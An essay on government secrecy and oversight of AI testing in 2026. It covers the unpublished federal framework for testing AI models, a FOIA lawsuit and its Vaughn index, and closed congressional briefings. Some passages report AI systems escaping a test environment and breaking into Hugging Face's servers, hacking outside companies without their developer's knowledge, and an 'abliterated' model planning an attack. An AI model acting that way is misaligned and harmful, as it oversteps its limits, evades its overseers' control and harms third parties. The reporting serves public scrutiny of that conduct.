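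Officials can also hide a rule by publishing a statute and concealing what they take it to mean. In 2006 a federal surveillance court began reading section 215 of the Patriot Act as permission to collect records of most telephone calls in the United States, but its interpretation was classified. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about it, warned in 2011 that Americans would be "stunned" by how the government was using the act, but he could not legally explain why. The public found out in 2013, when the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked a court order. In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection and told officials to publish the court's significant interpretations as far as security allows.

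Whether the people subject to a rule know about it matters more than how widely knowledge of it has spread, which is what Pozen's scale of secrecy measures. Writing before the leak, Pozen doubted that "secret laws" are ever very deep secrets, because the officials who enforce them have to know what they say. On this scale, the interpretation of section 215 was some way from the deepest kind of secret, because judges, some members of Congress and the telephone companies knew about it.

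Suppose the government shows its testing standard in confidence to the five companies that must meet it. The White House's unpublished framework for testing AI models makes this a real possibility. Those companies can comply, so Bentham's complaint does not apply to them. But a start-up that plans to release its first powerful model next year has no warning of what the standard requires, and the five companies may have helped to shape it. Everyone else has a stake too. Pozen argues that all citizens can claim a right to information about what a democracy does, because the government acts in their name. Utility customers may never have to meet the standard, but they will live with the results if it is too weak.

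AI testers have a good reason to keep their exact questions private, because developers who see them can train a model to answer those questions without making it any safer. Testers can still publish the abilities they look for, the result that counts as failure and what happens to a model that fails, just as driving examiners publish the skills a driver needs but not the test route. Occasionally the standard itself will contain a dangerous detail, such as the name of a control system with a known weakness. Officials can remove that detail and mark where it was.

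### Can citizens judge a secret they cannot see?

The political theorist Rahul Sagar argued in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that publicity about secrecy provides less accountability than it seems to. Citizens can approve a general policy of keeping military plans secret, but they would have to see the plans to know whether officials are abusing the policy. Judges and legislators can inspect the plans on citizens' behalf, but they often do so in secret too, and citizens cannot easily tell whether these overseers are vigilant, ill-informed or complicit. Voters who heard Senator Wyden's warning, for example, had to decide whether to trust him or the officials who disagreed, without seeing what they disagreed about.

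The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon has a related worry about shallow secrets that conceal illegal conduct. Pozen's example of a shallow secret is a set of photographs of prisoner abuse that everyone knows an agency is withholding. People who know the photographs exist can sue for them, but they still don't know how bad the abuse was. An agency could also promptly announce that it is keeping secrets and still have no right to hide what they contain.

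Sagar considered leaks as a remedy and found them unreliable. Leakers choose which documents to release, may misjudge the danger, and may be pursuing a grudge or a political campaign. The public cannot weigh the motives of anonymous leakers, and employers can retaliate against those who give their names. Sagar thought leaks defensible only under strict conditions, such as clear evidence of wrongdoing. A legislature that relies on leaks to expose bad secrets therefore depends on the courage and judgment of individual leakers.

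Much of this objection holds when facts and discussions are kept secret. A committee that announces a closed briefing on AI gives citizens a reason to ask questions but no way to check the answers. It can reduce the problem by admitting people with opposing interests and setting a date for releasing the record. Citizens can then judge the secrecy only later, but that may still deter officials who expect to be in office when the record comes out. Sagar's point counts against secret rules, however. If citizens can't judge what they can't see, that is another reason to show them the rules, and officials are free to publish most of them.

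Another objection to openness is that companies can use records requests to slow down the agencies that regulate them, while having no matching duty to open their own files. An AI developer could ask a small testing office for every email about its model and occupy the staff for months. In *Transparency's Ideological Drift* (2018), Pozen argued that American reformers of the early twentieth century wanted publicity to control powerful companies, but that transparency later became a way to restrain government.

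*The Limits of Transparency* (The American Interest, 2015) adds that few citizens have the time or knowledge to use what governments release, and recommends more attention to the formal and informal intermediaries who act for them. Citizens' lack of time and knowledge is a serious objection to releasing huge quantities of documents in the hope that voters will read them, but a weaker one to publishing a testing standard of a few dozen pages, which rival companies, state officials and academic engineers would have good reason to read closely.

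Publishing a rule also takes a regulator little work, because officials post the text once and need not search their emails to answer each records request. The imbalance that Pozen described is a reason to ask for openness from companies too. If an agency has to publish the standard it applies to AI models, companies that asked for changes to it can be required to publish what they asked for.

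## The unpublished federal framework for testing AI models

In the summer of 2026 the White House wrote a seven-page document on how the government would examine powerful AI models before their release. Officials showed it to a group of companies but refused to publish it. After a nonprofit group sued for the text, the government had to list the records it was withholding and give a legal reason for each. Readers can use the list to apply the distinction between facts, discussions and rules to real documents.

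### What the president's order classified

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order gave a group of agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up ways to test AI models and to work with their developers.

The tests measure how well a model can attack computer systems, and the order made the testing process classified. Officials use this process to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models qualify. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

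The order did not classify the arrangement with developers, which it called a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will count as covered, and can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners" together, organizations that receive the model early to improve the security of critical infrastructure. The order counts the 30 days back from the date the developer gives the model to these partners, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release, which comes later.

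The order promises developers confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property. It also states that it does not authorize any mandatory license for new models. It does not require officials to publish the framework or to keep it secret.

Congress knew little more than the public at this stage. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model or explain how agencies would pay for the new work. It also warned that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out or officials defined covered models too narrowly.

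### Reviews before the framework existed

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, had examined AI models for their developers and published some of its findings. On June 9 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The officials were worried that people could use advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

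Three weeks later Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the center resume publishing, as the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) announced. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praises the center's public comparisons of Chinese and American models. The letter shows that a senator from the president's party took the *Journal*'s article seriously, but it cites that article, so it isn't independent evidence that the pause happened.

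The center published its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September, but that model was Chinese and already public, so it remains unclear whether the center may publish findings about unreleased American models. Even before June, the center had no firm duty to publish such findings. Its parent agency's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, as the Congressional Research Service noted.

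On June 12 another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive. Anthropic suspended access worldwide to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the government had never before used this export authority to control access to an AI model. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30. In the meantime only "trusted partners" could use Mythos 5, and the government did not say who they were or how it had chosen them.

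OpenAI also agreed in late June to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials worked with the company before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google gave the government early access to a model later that month. The government was therefore reviewing models and helping to decide who could use them before it had finished the rules for doing so.

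### GOLD EAGLE

The order also directed the Treasury Department to work with the AI industry and the operators of critical infrastructure to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House launched it on July 14 under the name GOLD EAGLE. It is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, check that reported flaws are real, decide which ones to fix first and help distribute the patches.

The White House announced that GOLD EAGLE had begun taking in flaws, but it did not disclose the participating companies, their terms or the program's legal basis. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 makes companies more willing to share information by protecting them from some lawsuits when they do. These protections had lapsed for about six weeks in fall 2025, and Congress had extended them only until September 30, 2026. A senior official said at the launch that without another renewal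 "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Congress therefore had to decide whether to renew a law the program relied on, although the administration had not published the program's terms.

### What the companies saw and what leaked

On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the framework had been finished by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The official would not describe the contents and said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

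Officials went through the document with company staff the next day. Forlini found that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. Shortly before the meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. This seems to conflict with the account of the draft, unless the companies had commented on an early version and were still waiting for the final one.

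Only companies in the process would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. People briefed on the meetings soon described some of those details. A covered model is a closed-source model (one the public cannot download) with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The framework did not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the review, developers would limit their own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would review models together. They encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions.

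The framework left out open models, which anyone can download, and stated that nothing in it restricted them after release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, which is a reason to test it before release, though someone could also use this to defend the exemption. An open model such as GLM-5.3 would have fallen outside the review, whatever its hacking abilities.

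The exemption is also a reason people might want to know what each company requested. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang advocates open models, had staff at the August 4 meeting, and Huang had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before. No public evidence connects these meetings to the exemption. If officials published the text along with the changes companies requested, outsiders could see whether any company had asked for the exemption.

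### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, sent Freedom of Information Act requests to four agencies on August 7. It requested the text of the framework, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the names of the companies involved, and the legal authority for both programs, and asked for a quick response. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had few people to search for the records.

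Protect Democracy sued on September 1. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) asked the federal district court in Washington to order a faster response, because each new model would pass through the review under rules that nobody outside could examine. Statements from several outsiders, including a California state senator, accompanied the request. The group did not ask for the classified tests or the threshold for covered models.

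The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By September 15 the two sides had agreed to narrow the request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the records showing legal authority.

On October 30 the cyber director's office replied that it would release nothing, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. With its letter came a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. Protect Democracy posted both documents. The index covers 30 records with 60 pages, as Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) sets out:

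| Record | Pages | Date | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

None of the records is described as the terms of GOLD EAGLE. The earliest message about trusted partners was sent more than five weeks before the date of the framework, which fits the reports that officials were choosing partners before they had finished the rules.

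### The four exemptions

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified. The letter claims that release "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", language close to the definition of Top Secret. But the official who spoke to reporters in August implied that the framework was unclassified, and the White House had gone through it with staff from various companies.

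Several explanations could reconcile these facts. The official may have spoken imprecisely. Part of the framework may have been classified from the start, with only the rest shown to people without clearances. Or officials may have classified the document later. The executive order on classification allows this even after someone has requested a record, if the government has not released it to the public and a senior official directs the decision. The same question arises about the emails, because officials may not send classified information through ordinary email.

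Exemption 3 covers information that another law requires agencies to withhold. The government cites the 2015 cybersecurity law, which keeps certain cyber threat information and defensive measures out of public records when companies share them with the government. An unfixed flaw that a company sent to GOLD EAGLE would fit that description well. The law less clearly covers a framework that officials wrote themselves, although parts of it might repeat what companies told them.

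Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. The government says it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to claim in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), holding that a company's information can qualify if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government under a promise of privacy. A list of an AI developer's customers could well meet that standard, but the government's decision to approve some of those customers is its own information, and a court might treat it differently.

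Exemption 5 covers internal government communications that would be privileged in a lawsuit. The case for using it is fairly strong for the draft order, which includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel and so records lawyers' advice on an unfinished decision. The case is weaker for the framework, because the White House had announced that it was complete, and the deliberative process privilege would not normally cover a finished rule. Officials had also shown the framework to companies with their own interests at stake. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat an agency's communications with outside groups pursuing their own interests as internal.

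The government has a better argument in the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents as well as drafts. A similar claim failed in 2013, when the State Department tried to withhold an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid. A judge in the same Washington court ordered its release because officials had distributed it widely within the government, and warned against governing by "secret law". Other judges do not have to follow that ruling, and the case did not involve a national security claim.

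The office also said it could not reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release, which the act requires where possible. That is hard to believe of what the framework says about open models, which does not give attackers a method and had been in the news for almost three months. A leak does not legally oblige an agency to release the same information. A judge can read the seven pages in private to check the government's claim, although courts usually defer to agencies on national security. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions when it published its account on November 6.

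### The government's reasons

The White House declined to explain its decision in August, so its reasons are known mainly from the order and the October letter. Some of them are good. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, told Axios that AI laboratories might "game" the benchmarks that regulation needs, which is a reason to keep the exact tests from them. Publishing exactly how the government stores unreleased models would help anyone planning to steal one. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting model details and data on cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers.

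Publicity may also harm trusted partners. A hospital or bank with early access to a powerful hacking model is a tempting target for foreign intelligence services. If its name is published, rival AI companies also learn who the developer is selling to.

The government can also argue that secrecy makes companies willing to take part. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports that in October Cairncross called for closer work with industry and warned against overregulation. Since the order does not compel developers to hand over their models, they might refuse if they expected their commercial secrets to come out. This is a strong reason to protect what companies submit, but a much weaker reason to hide the rules for submitting it. Secrecy about the rules may even discourage companies from taking part. People in the industry told Semafor that firms that were not briefed might stay out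 because they don't know what they would be agreeing to.

### Objections from several sides

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) supports rigorous testing. Its main objection is that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products and which customers get them first, without any law authorizing it to do so. The group thinks the administration has too often used regulation to reward and punish companies. Earlier in 2026, for example, the administration declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already argued in June that the administration's openness to outside interests weakened trust in its oversight of AI.

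Supporters of free markets were also unhappy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, told Semafor that the White House was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but finds it hard to build a business around "a moving target". Chris McGuire, who studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling".

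Thierer feared too much government control, but other critics suspected that the review was too weak. *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, says that the leaked parts do not seem to address many of the main concerns about AI safety. Neither side can show that it is right without the full text, and officials cannot convincingly answer either side while they withhold it.

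Protect Democracy also compared the government with the companies it was reviewing. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident, and two independent research groups published their own analysis of how about 700 AI agents had taken part. Outsiders could use these reports to improve their own safeguards, but they could not find out whether the federal review tested for the same problem. The comparison shows that a company can publish a detailed account of a dangerous event, but it is limited because OpenAI was explaining one past failure while the government was protecting a continuing program.

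### Facts, discussions and rules in the federal file

The withheld records, together with the material that Protect Democracy did not request, contain facts, discussions and rules, often in the same document.

| Item | Kind | What officials could publish | What they could keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests | Facts | The abilities they test | The exact tasks and answers |
| Threshold for a covered model | Rule with sensitive details | The kinds of ability that count and who decides | Scores that would help a developer evade the review |
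| Framework | Rule | Nearly all of it | How and where agencies guard the models |
| Messages about trusted partners | Facts about companies, and decisions under a rule | How officials choose partners, and how many there are | Names, for a limited time |
| Draft executive order | Discussion | The law that officials finally relied on | The lawyers' advice |
| GOLD EAGLE terms | Rule | The terms | Unfixed flaws that companies report |
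| CAISI's evaluations | Facts | Overall results | Methods and results that point to unfixed flaws |

The order describes the process as voluntary, so defenders of the secrecy might answer that nobody has to obey the framework and the objection that people can't follow a law they haven't seen does not apply. But Anthropic learned in June that the government could force its models offline in 90 minutes, and a developer with that experience may not feel free to decline a review. The framework also affects companies that never volunteered. A small security company that does not become a trusted partner may have to compete with one that received the best model weeks earlier, and it cannot find out how to qualify.

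The threshold is a harder case because it is a rule that also gives clues about what the NSA's tests contain. Developers need to know roughly where it lies to plan a release, and the order lets officials tell them. Officials could tell the public that a model is covered if it can, for example, break into a well-defended network without human help, while keeping the score and the test network secret.

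The legal basis for the programs should be the easiest thing to disclose, because officials could name the statutes they rely on in a sentence or two without revealing their lawyers' advice. The only record the government identified on the legal basis is a draft order written before the president signed the final one, and seven weeks before GOLD EAGLE began.

Any secrecy about the partners' names should have an end date. Once a developer has released a model publicly, an attacker gains little from knowing who had it a month earlier. A company may still want to hide its customer list from rivals, but officials would then have to defend the secrecy on commercial grounds and could no longer claim that disclosure would gravely damage national security.

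## Whether legislators can check what they are told in private

In October 2026, Democrats in Congress were still pressing the White House for the AI testing framework that companies had seen two months earlier, as Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. Elected representatives can examine secrets on the public's behalf, as defenders of confidentiality often argue, only if they can compare what they hear with evidence the speaker does not control and then act on it. Otherwise, a private briefing leaves them almost as dependent on the speaker as the public is.

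### The House committee's sessions in spring 2026

Within about three weeks, the House Homeland Security Committee arranged private sessions on AI with government researchers and with two developers.

| | April 22 | April 23 | May 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who presented | Researchers from a Homeland Security Department center | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Anthropic |
| Who was invited | All House members | Committee staff | The committee |
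| Classified? | Apparently not | Yes | Apparently not |
| Subject | AI models without safeguards | New models with hacking abilities | Live demonstration of Mythos |

The researchers on April 22 came from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center, which studies how extremists use new technology. They brought American and foreign models but concealed the models' names. The committee reposted Politico's account as *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026). In the center's research, users had asked two models to plan an attack on that summer's celebration in Washington of the country's 250th anniversary. The model that still had its safeguards refused, but the other gave step-by-step instructions because it was "abliterated", meaning someone had disabled its ability to refuse.

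Members could also ask the models their own questions. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the committee, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said afterwards that models without safeguards had answered the question "How do I make a nuclear bomb?" August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called the session "very scary".

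Choosing the questions gave members some protection against a rehearsed demonstration. They could see that the models did not refuse, but few could judge whether the answers were any good. A model can answer a question about nuclear bombs with no more detail than an encyclopedia, or with confident mistakes. A weapons physicist could have judged the answers, and could have repeated the test later if the researchers had named the models.

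The next day's briefings are harder to assess because they were classified. An aide told Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed their new models, the risks to critical infrastructure, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models. Garbarino's public statement praised "productive partnerships between industry and government" and said such meetings help Congress ask the right questions. OpenAI said it had held several other briefings for House and Senate committees that week. Nobody published the companies' claims in a form that outsiders could check against later events.

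On May 13 Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to the committee. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, presented with a colleague from the company's national security staff. According to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*, the committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, did not attend, and neither did the leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez. Ogles had a scheduling conflict, and Ramirez expected a summary from staff. Committee Democrats were asking for a separate classified briefing, which suggests that this one was not classified.

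Public accounts of the demonstration differ on what the model did. According to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, an aide who was there told reporters that members saw how AI can "identify and reason through software vulnerabilities". About six weeks later, Garbarino said that Anthropic's staff had told the model to "find a vulnerability in a bank and empty accounts", and that it did so and then fixed the flaw. The committee published his remarks as *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026).

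Neither account makes clear whether the bank was a simulation, who chose it, how many attempts the model needed, or how much help it had. An engineer would ask these questions first, because a company can pick a target it knows its model can defeat. The committee's rules do not require transcripts of briefings, so the absent members had to rely on other people's memories.

The aide and Garbarino both concluded that federal agencies needed access to models like Mythos. They may well have been right, but the conclusion also suited Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over being designated a supply chain risk. Members asked about that dispute during the session. When a company supplies evidence on a question that affects its own interests, a committee has good reason to want a second opinion.

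In June the cybersecurity subcommittee did hear from outsiders at a hearing on AI and security. The four witnesses came from Google, a security start-up, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry group that Anthropic helped found) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties organization. Because the hearing was public, anyone could challenge their testimony. But none of these witnesses had been there to question the demonstration the committee saw a month earlier. The committee would have learned more by inviting one or two independent engineers in May, under the same promise of confidentiality.

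Claims about a model are even harder to check before its release, because only the developer and any testers it has admitted can run it. In July, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to brief officials and lawmakers on the company's next generation of models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026).

### What Senator Warner said about Mythos

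Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee and has about as much access to secrets as any legislator. By mid-May he had told Politico that General Joshua Rudd had briefed him and the committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, on Mythos. Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks. Warner gave no details at the time.

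On June 11, at an open hearing of the Senate Banking Committee, Warner argued that the government should require tests of powerful models before their release. He said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to Rudd.

None of the witnesses that day could speak for the NSA. Those listed in the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) came from a technology trade association, two conservative think tanks and the AI Now Institute. Three days earlier, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, had complained in a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the hearing would include no Trump administration officials.

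The remark attracted wide attention only after *The Economist* quoted it in an article about the government's restrictions on Mythos. Over the weekend of June 20, social media users turned it into "NSA confirms a breach", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI*, though the agency had confirmed nothing. In *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*, the news site Security Affairs wrongly placed the remark in a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing and wrongly narrowed "our classified systems" to the NSA and Cyber Command.

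Some readers connected the test with the government's June 12 order that made Anthropic withdraw its best models. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* suggested that the story helped explain the order. But IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, citing *Fortune*, attributed the order to concerns that Amazon's chief executive had reportedly raised with the Treasury secretary after Amazon researchers got a Mythos-class model to describe restricted attack methods.

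Shashank Joshi, the *Economist* editor who wrote the article, said on June 21 that it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally. Joshi thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and regretted leaving out such caveats. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that a US official then told Joshi that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. The official said the NSA had been red-teaming its internal networks, meaning that authorized testers were attacking them to find weaknesses.

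On June 23 an official gave the Associated Press a more specific correction. Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time, according to WGAU's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The difference matters because a flaw in one program may not give an attacker access if other defenses hold. The official did not rule out that the testers got in eventually.

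The public therefore had a named senator's account of a private conversation and corrections from unnamed officials. The two corrections may have come from the same person. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press. Nobody disclosed which systems the testers attacked or whether they started with an insider's access. The testers could not easily repeat the exercise, because the agency's red teams had lost access to Mythos after the June order, according to Joshi's source.

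Warner's disclosure did some good, since the public learned that the government had tested an AI model against its own secret networks and that the results had alarmed an informed senator. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives offered a partial check in a letter opposing the export order. They called Mythos "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to the version of the Associated Press story in the Winnipeg Free Press (2026). But they were judging the model from their own work and had no access to the classified test.

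The NSA could have settled much of the argument without helping an attacker by publishing the number of systems tested, the share in which the model found a serious flaw, the share it broke into, and how much human help it had. None of these figures would have identified a vulnerable system. Warner could also have asked for such a summary in writing before speaking, which would have reduced the risk of misremembering a technical briefing.

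### The Iraq estimate that few senators read

Even a detailed written report helps only if legislators read it. In October 2002, about ten days before the Senate voted to authorize war against Iraq, intelligence agencies gave Congress a 92-page classified National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. Every senator could read it, and so could aides with security clearances.

The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report* describes a 2007 survey of senators who had taken part in the vote. Twenty-two said they had read the whole document, 38 had not or could not recall, and the rest declined to comment or did not reply. *The Washington Post* had reported in 2004, citing aides who had guarded the document, that no more than six senators had read past the five-page summary. The Intelligence Committee later said there was no record of who had read it. In *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*,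 Brooks Jackson of FactCheck.org suspected that 22 was too high because by 2007 senators had reason to be embarrassed about not having read it.

Many senators relied on briefings instead. John Kerry, who voted for the war, said he had read only the summary because "I got it from them straight", meaning from senior administration officials. Bob Smith, a Republican from New Hampshire, thought the briefings were so thorough that senators commonly did not read whole reports. But the briefers worked for an administration that wanted the war, while the full text recorded disagreements among the administration's own agencies. Energy Department experts doubted that certain aluminum tubes were meant for enriching uranium, and State Department analysts saw no "compelling case" that Iraq had a comprehensive nuclear weapons program.

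Bob Graham, the Florida Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, read these dissents, voted against the war and urged colleagues to read them too. The public could not compare the agencies' claims with the dissents as he had. The committee later criticized the "systematic alteration" of the classified text in the version released to the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. One example was a passage in which the agencies had admitted having "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile.

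There is only weak evidence that the Senate would have voted differently if more members had read the estimate. Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, read it and came away believing that Iraq had the weapons. Even the skeptics at the State Department saw signs of a limited nuclear effort. The briefings did not persuade everyone either. Russ Feingold, a Wisconsin Democrat, was unconvinced after attending them and looking at a draft.

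The estimate was also wrong. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the estimate's main judgments were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports (Kerr 2004, *Senate Panel Blasts Pre-War Intelligence*). A senator who read all 92 pages would have found the dissents but not the raw reports that the agencies had misjudged. To check the main conclusion, somebody working for Congress would have had to examine those reports before the vote. The committee's staff examined them afterwards and wrote more than 500 pages on what they found.

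A committee studying an AI model faces a similar problem. A developer's summary resembles the estimate's five-page version, its full safety report resembles the 92 pages, and the model's outputs, with the record of what testers did to produce them, correspond to the raw intelligence. On August 10, 2026, a group of House members asked Anthropic for this third kind of evidence. The company had disclosed three incidents in which its models hacked outside companies without Anthropic's knowledge, but it had not released the relevant logs, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026). Logs record what a model did at each step, so an engineer could use them to test the company's account. If they contain dangerous details, a committee could examine them in private. This is one of the best uses of confidentiality, because it gives legislators more evidence than the company could safely publish.

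### Knowing a secret without being able to explain it

In 2011, as the Senate was about to extend the Patriot Act, Senator Ron Wyden warned his colleagues about a secret official interpretation of the law. He could not describe the interpretation, so he told them that it was "almost as if there are two Patriot Acts" and that many of them had not read the one that mattered. His office published the speech in *Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made Public* (2011).

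Wyden and Mark Udall, a Colorado Democrat on the same committee, proposed an amendment that would have made the attorney general publish the government's interpretation without describing any particular intelligence program. They set it aside when the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, promised a hearing. Congress then extended the law over Wyden's opposition.

According to an NPR story carried by KPCW, Assistant Attorney General Ronald Weich wrote to the two senators in October 2011 that Congress had known about the classified uses of the provision in detail and had still renewed it. Weich and Wyden could both have been right. Officials may have given members a chance to learn the details, and many members may not have taken it, as happened with the Iraq estimate. Private briefings carry this risk in general, because the executive branch can cite a briefing as proof that Congress consented,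 even if members didn't understand it or didn't attend.

Senators Wyden and Udall were partly able to check what they were told. *Secret Law* quotes a letter in which they explained that they had at first been inclined to take the executive branch's claims about the program "at face value", but grew doubtful about its usefulness. Although they had the access and diligence that most of their colleagues lacked in 2002, for two years they could persuade almost nobody. They could make their argument in detail only after the leaks of 2013. That July, Udall called on the Senate floor for an end to the bulk collection of phone records (Congressional Record, 2013).

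### A briefing for one party

On October 29, 2025, Defense Department officials gave a group of Republican senators, and no Democrats, a classified briefing on the legal justification for American military strikes on boats that the administration accused of smuggling drugs. The strikes had killed 61 people by then. Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, said he had not known until he arrived that Democrats were excluded and would have preferred to do it differently, according to Roll Call's *Warner demands intel sharing after secret GOP Venezuela briefing*.

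Sen. Mark Warner called the exclusion "indefensible and dangerous" in a 2025 statement from his office, *Warner Blasts Trump Administration for Holding Partisan National Security Briefing*. He said Secretary of State Marco Rubio had personally promised him the legal opinion a week earlier. The White House replied that the department had held nine bipartisan briefings on the strikes and was planning more.

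A bipartisan briefing the next day was not much more useful. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, said the Pentagon withdrew its lawyers without notice from a classified session of the House Armed Services Committee. Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, complained that the briefers stayed only a short time to answer questions. Nobody in the room could answer the committee's main question, but officials could still truthfully say they had briefed the whole committee.

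When officials leave the opposition party out of a briefing, they exclude the people most motivated to find flaws in the government's account. In this case, reporters revealed the briefing the same day.

Members of both parties attended the House committee's AI sessions in 2026, but this did not guarantee disagreement. A person who attended the Mythos briefing told CyberScoop that members "on both sides" were focused on keeping the American lead in AI. When the parties share a concern that also serves the speaker's interests, a committee needs someone else to question what the speaker says.

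### What a state legislator cannot read

State legislators often have no briefing to check. Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, signed a declaration on August 30 supporting Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the federal framework (Becker 2026, *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker*). He said that no member of the California legislature was allowed to read the framework, although they were about to vote on a bill that might overlap with it.

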